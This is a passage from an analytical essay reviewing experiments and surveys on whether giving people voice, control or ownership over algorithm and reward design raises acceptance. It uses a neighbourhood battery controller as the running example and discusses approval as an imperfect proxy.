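Influence over the design might have put off a few students or won over a third of them. If it really raises acceptance from 44% to 58%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. To detect that effect four times in five, the researchers would have needed about 190 students per group.

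The last row matters most for the claim that control over results works better than influence over the design. One kind of influence had a significant effect and the other did not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true gap of 11 points would take about 310 students per group. Gubaydullina and colleagues mention another possible reason for the weaker result, which is that they had told students sentiment had only a moderate effect on the price, so influence over it may have seemed to have little value.

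### Robots, shared food and feedback

Other experiments suggest that people value a way to intervene. Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023), in *Do it my way!*, simulated a robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. They trained it with a reward for delivering food quickly and a penalty for spilling it. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.37 when people could only watch, 3.30 when they could stop the arm, and 3.47 when they could also adjust its position. Most of the gain came from the stop button. The analysis covers only 15 people, many of them software engineers, and none influenced the reward.

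In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) distinguish process control, which is influence over the evidence and rules behind a decision, from outcome control, which is the power to change the decision afterwards. Neighbours who help to set a reward have process control, and they also have outcome control if they can stop the battery on a particular night.

In their experiment, 71 people in 23 groups divided snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person entered preferences, and an algorithm proposed a division. Participants rated the division's fairness three times: immediately, after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for, and after a chance to change the division together. The explanation raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. After the chance to make changes, all the groups considered the algorithm's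 division fair, although only 22% of the groups had changed anything.

This result is hard to interpret because every group went through the stages in the same order and no comparison group skipped the last stage. That stage also included a conversation, which many participants said helped them understand the others' preferences. Ratings may have risen because people had control, because they had talked, or for both reasons.

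Taking part can also reduce trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that asking users for feedback on a machine-learning system reduced their trust in it and made them think it less accurate. This is the paper's main result and is stated in its title, but Gubaydullina and colleagues cite the paper for the view that people want to influence algorithms. One plausible reason for the loss of trust is that people notice more mistakes when they look for them. If the company asks the maintenance team to mark every bad decision the battery controller makes, the team may come to think worse of the controller even as it improves.

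Researchers who train robots with human feedback seldom check whether involvement raises acceptance. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found only one that measured trust. Their experiment, with 44 people in virtual reality, compared two ways of collecting feedback on how close a robot came to others. It measured perceived safety, workload and sense of control, but not acceptance. Every participant gave feedback, so the experiment cannot show how giving feedback affects people's attitudes.

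### Reading that others had a say

Most of the battery's neighbours will never attend a workshop and will, at best, read that others did. Large surveys resemble this situation more closely than laboratory experiments do.

König and colleagues, in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, surveyed more than 3,000 Germans about algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer. Each person chose ten times between two versions of an algorithm and no algorithm. The versions differed in cost, how many burglaries or cancers they caught, who could inspect them, and whether stakeholders had no role, gave opinions or had to consent.

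Involvement made people more likely to choose an algorithm. In the burglary study, there was no sign that consent mattered more than opinions. Effectiveness had by far the strongest influence. Transparency mattered somewhat more than involvement and was worth about four percentage points of detection when the algorithms were weak, and more than six when they were strong. König and colleagues conclude that people will give up involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

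Whether these gains seem small depends on how they are measured. An algorithm that predicts 9% of burglaries instead of 5% predicts nearly twice as many. One that detects 91% of skin cancers instead of 85% misses 9 in 100 instead of 15. Someone who prefers such a gain to having strangers consulted may still care a good deal about consultation.

The survey also had a single agreed measure of success. A battery has no such measure until someone decides how to weigh revenue, wear and noise against one another, and stakeholders would help to make that decision. If the company tells the neighbours that its controller is 10% more effective, they can reasonably ask what it is more effective at.

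Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 US adults to judge five proposals each for algorithms in government programmes. The proposals varied at random in nine respects. People found an algorithm more acceptable if those affected would receive notice, an explanation and the option of a hearing, and if a human took part in the decision. Haim and Yogev had also expected stakeholder engagement to raise acceptance, but they do not list it among the key components of public support. This does not prove that engagement has no effect, but the features they do list all protect a person when the algorithm decides that person's own case, whereas engagement in the design may happen years earlier and involve other people.

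### Getting one's way

People also like decisions that favour them. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, showed 929 people scenarios in which an AI system allocated resources, and varied the outcome and how much the system revealed about its reasoning. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and intention to use the system. Transparency had no overall effect, which seems to conflict with the American finding that explanations help. Perhaps people think about safeguards when they judge a general proposal, but focus mostly on whether the outcome favours them when they picture their own result.

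Esch and colleagues did not vary involvement, so their study cannot show whether involvement matters more or less than the outcome. Their result still adds to the doubt about projects that both consult people and improve the policy.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue, and a visual display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display raised trust and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their wishes. For the battery, this suggests letting the neighbours hear why the owner needs the evening revenue, and letting the owner hear what a night of fan noise is like. The display changed what people knew about others, so the experiment does not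 show that taking part in a decision has the same effect.

### Four explanations

Involvement could raise acceptance in at least four ways. Each predicts higher approval in a different situation.

| What happens to a neighbour | Explanation that predicts higher approval |
|---|---|
| The company listens carefully, but the fans stay as loud as before | Voice |
| The neighbour gets a switch for quiet nights and never uses it | Control |
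| The neighbour writes the noise objective, which turns out the same as the engineer's | Ownership |
| The fans become quieter, though nobody asked the neighbour anything | Better results |

The idea of voice comes from research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made. Lee and colleagues explain in their study of shared food that people may consider the same outcome fair or unfair depending on the process behind it. Having a say in the process lets people influence the outcome in their favour and shows them that the decision-maker respects them. This sense of respect should survive a disappointing result, but probably not the discovery that the decision was made before they were consulted.

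The behavioural evidence is strongest for control, because students in the forecasting experiment had money at stake when they chose. Even a little control seems to have a large effect. Students used less than half of the adjustment they were allowed, and most of the groups sharing food did not change the division.

Ownership is the pride people take in things they have helped to make, often called the IKEA effect. According to *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023), Sun and Sundar found that people who set up a robot themselves rated it more highly, because they felt a sense of ownership and accomplishment. The benefit shrank when people found the process burdensome. Some people might resent a battery that took as much of their time as the lake projects took from steering group members. Only those who do the work feel ownership, so if eight of the 200 neighbours help to write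 the reward, ownership will not raise acceptance among the other 192.

Better results could explain most of what Bhat and Shi found, since the students did not set any weights and still trusted the program more when its weights suited them. If so, the company still has a reason to consult people who don't care about being consulted, because the engineer may not otherwise find out that the fans are the problem.

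The explanations are compatible, and several will usually apply in a real project. The differences matter because they affect what a company should do. If acceptance comes from having a voice, the company should hold good meetings, and if it comes from having control, the company should install a switch. If only results count, it could interview a few well-informed neighbours and spend the rest of the money on quieter fans.

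### From share prices to batteries

The forecasting experiment applies best to people who are free to reject a controller's advice, such as a plant operator deciding whether to follow a recommended schedule. The maintenance team could have a similar right. Suppose it could cancel hard cycling on one day in twenty, and that this reduced revenue by 50 euros and wear by half a unit per day on average. With wear priced at the owner's 50 euros a unit, the company would lose 25 euros a day. At the team's price of 120 euros, it would gain 10. Even the loss would be a small cost if the veto made the team willing to work with the controller.

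Unlike the students, who could ignore the program if they distrusted it, neighbours cannot opt out of the noise. Each student's adjustments affected only that student's pay, but one battery serves the whole street, so each of two hundred neighbours would have a tiny share of the control. The company also could not let people turn off the cooling fans while the cells were hot, so a switch would have to stop the battery instead, and the owner would lose money each time someone used it.

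Policing is closer to the neighbours' situation, because residents cannot opt out of it either. But respondents in the German survey judged a description for a few seconds, whereas people who live beside a battery learn what it does over months. Their own experience of it at night will probably come to matter more to them than anything they read about a consultation. The process could matter more for battery wear or carbon dioxide, which nobody outside the company can see or hear, because people have little else to judge by.

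Most of the laboratory participants were young and at a university, and their sessions lasted about an hour or less. The direction of the results may well hold elsewhere, because people like favourable outcomes and many like being able to intervene. But there is no good basis for applying the percentages to a battery, a dam or a heating system.

### Why acceptance does not show that a reward is right

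In the forecasting experiment, 29 of the 52 students who had no influence on the program turned it down, although those who chose it earned about a euro more. When students could adjust the forecasts, only 16 of 52 turned it down. Acceptance was 25 percentage points higher, though the forecasts were very slightly worse after the adjustments.

A company could exploit this by offering controls that do nothing. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future research might try giving users merely "the illusion of having control", because real adjustments can make forecasts worse. For example, the battery company could install a quiet-night switch that isn't connected to anything. This might raise approval for a while without improving the neighbours' sleep.

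Honest involvement can mislead people too. Lee and colleagues warn that interactive tools may create the illusion that an algorithm is fair. After seeing how their own preferences had shaped the division, 12 participants in the food experiment blamed any bad result on the people who had entered the numbers, not on the algorithm. Some also found it hard to say they were unhappy, because their score indicated otherwise. A neighbour who helped choose the weight on noise might likewise feel unable to complain about the noise, even if the fault was a badly placed microphone.

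Approval is a proxy and has the same weaknesses as other proxies. If the company chooses how to consult people only by how much approval each method produces, it has no reason to care whether anyone sleeps better. Approval also doesn't reflect what the people consulted can't observe. For example, the neighbours might unanimously support a controller that prices wear far too low, and the company would still lose money.

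Approval is more informative when it comes from people who have lived with the controller and have first-hand knowledge of what they are judging. Neighbours, for example, are better judges of fan noise at night than the engineer. How people are asked also matters. In the experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 93% of ratings were positive when the system prompted people for them, compared with 78% when people gave feedback whenever they wanted. The unprompted ratings also reflected how safe people felt much more accurately. The battery company should therefore let neighbours report a bad night when it happens and compare the reports with the noise records, instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.
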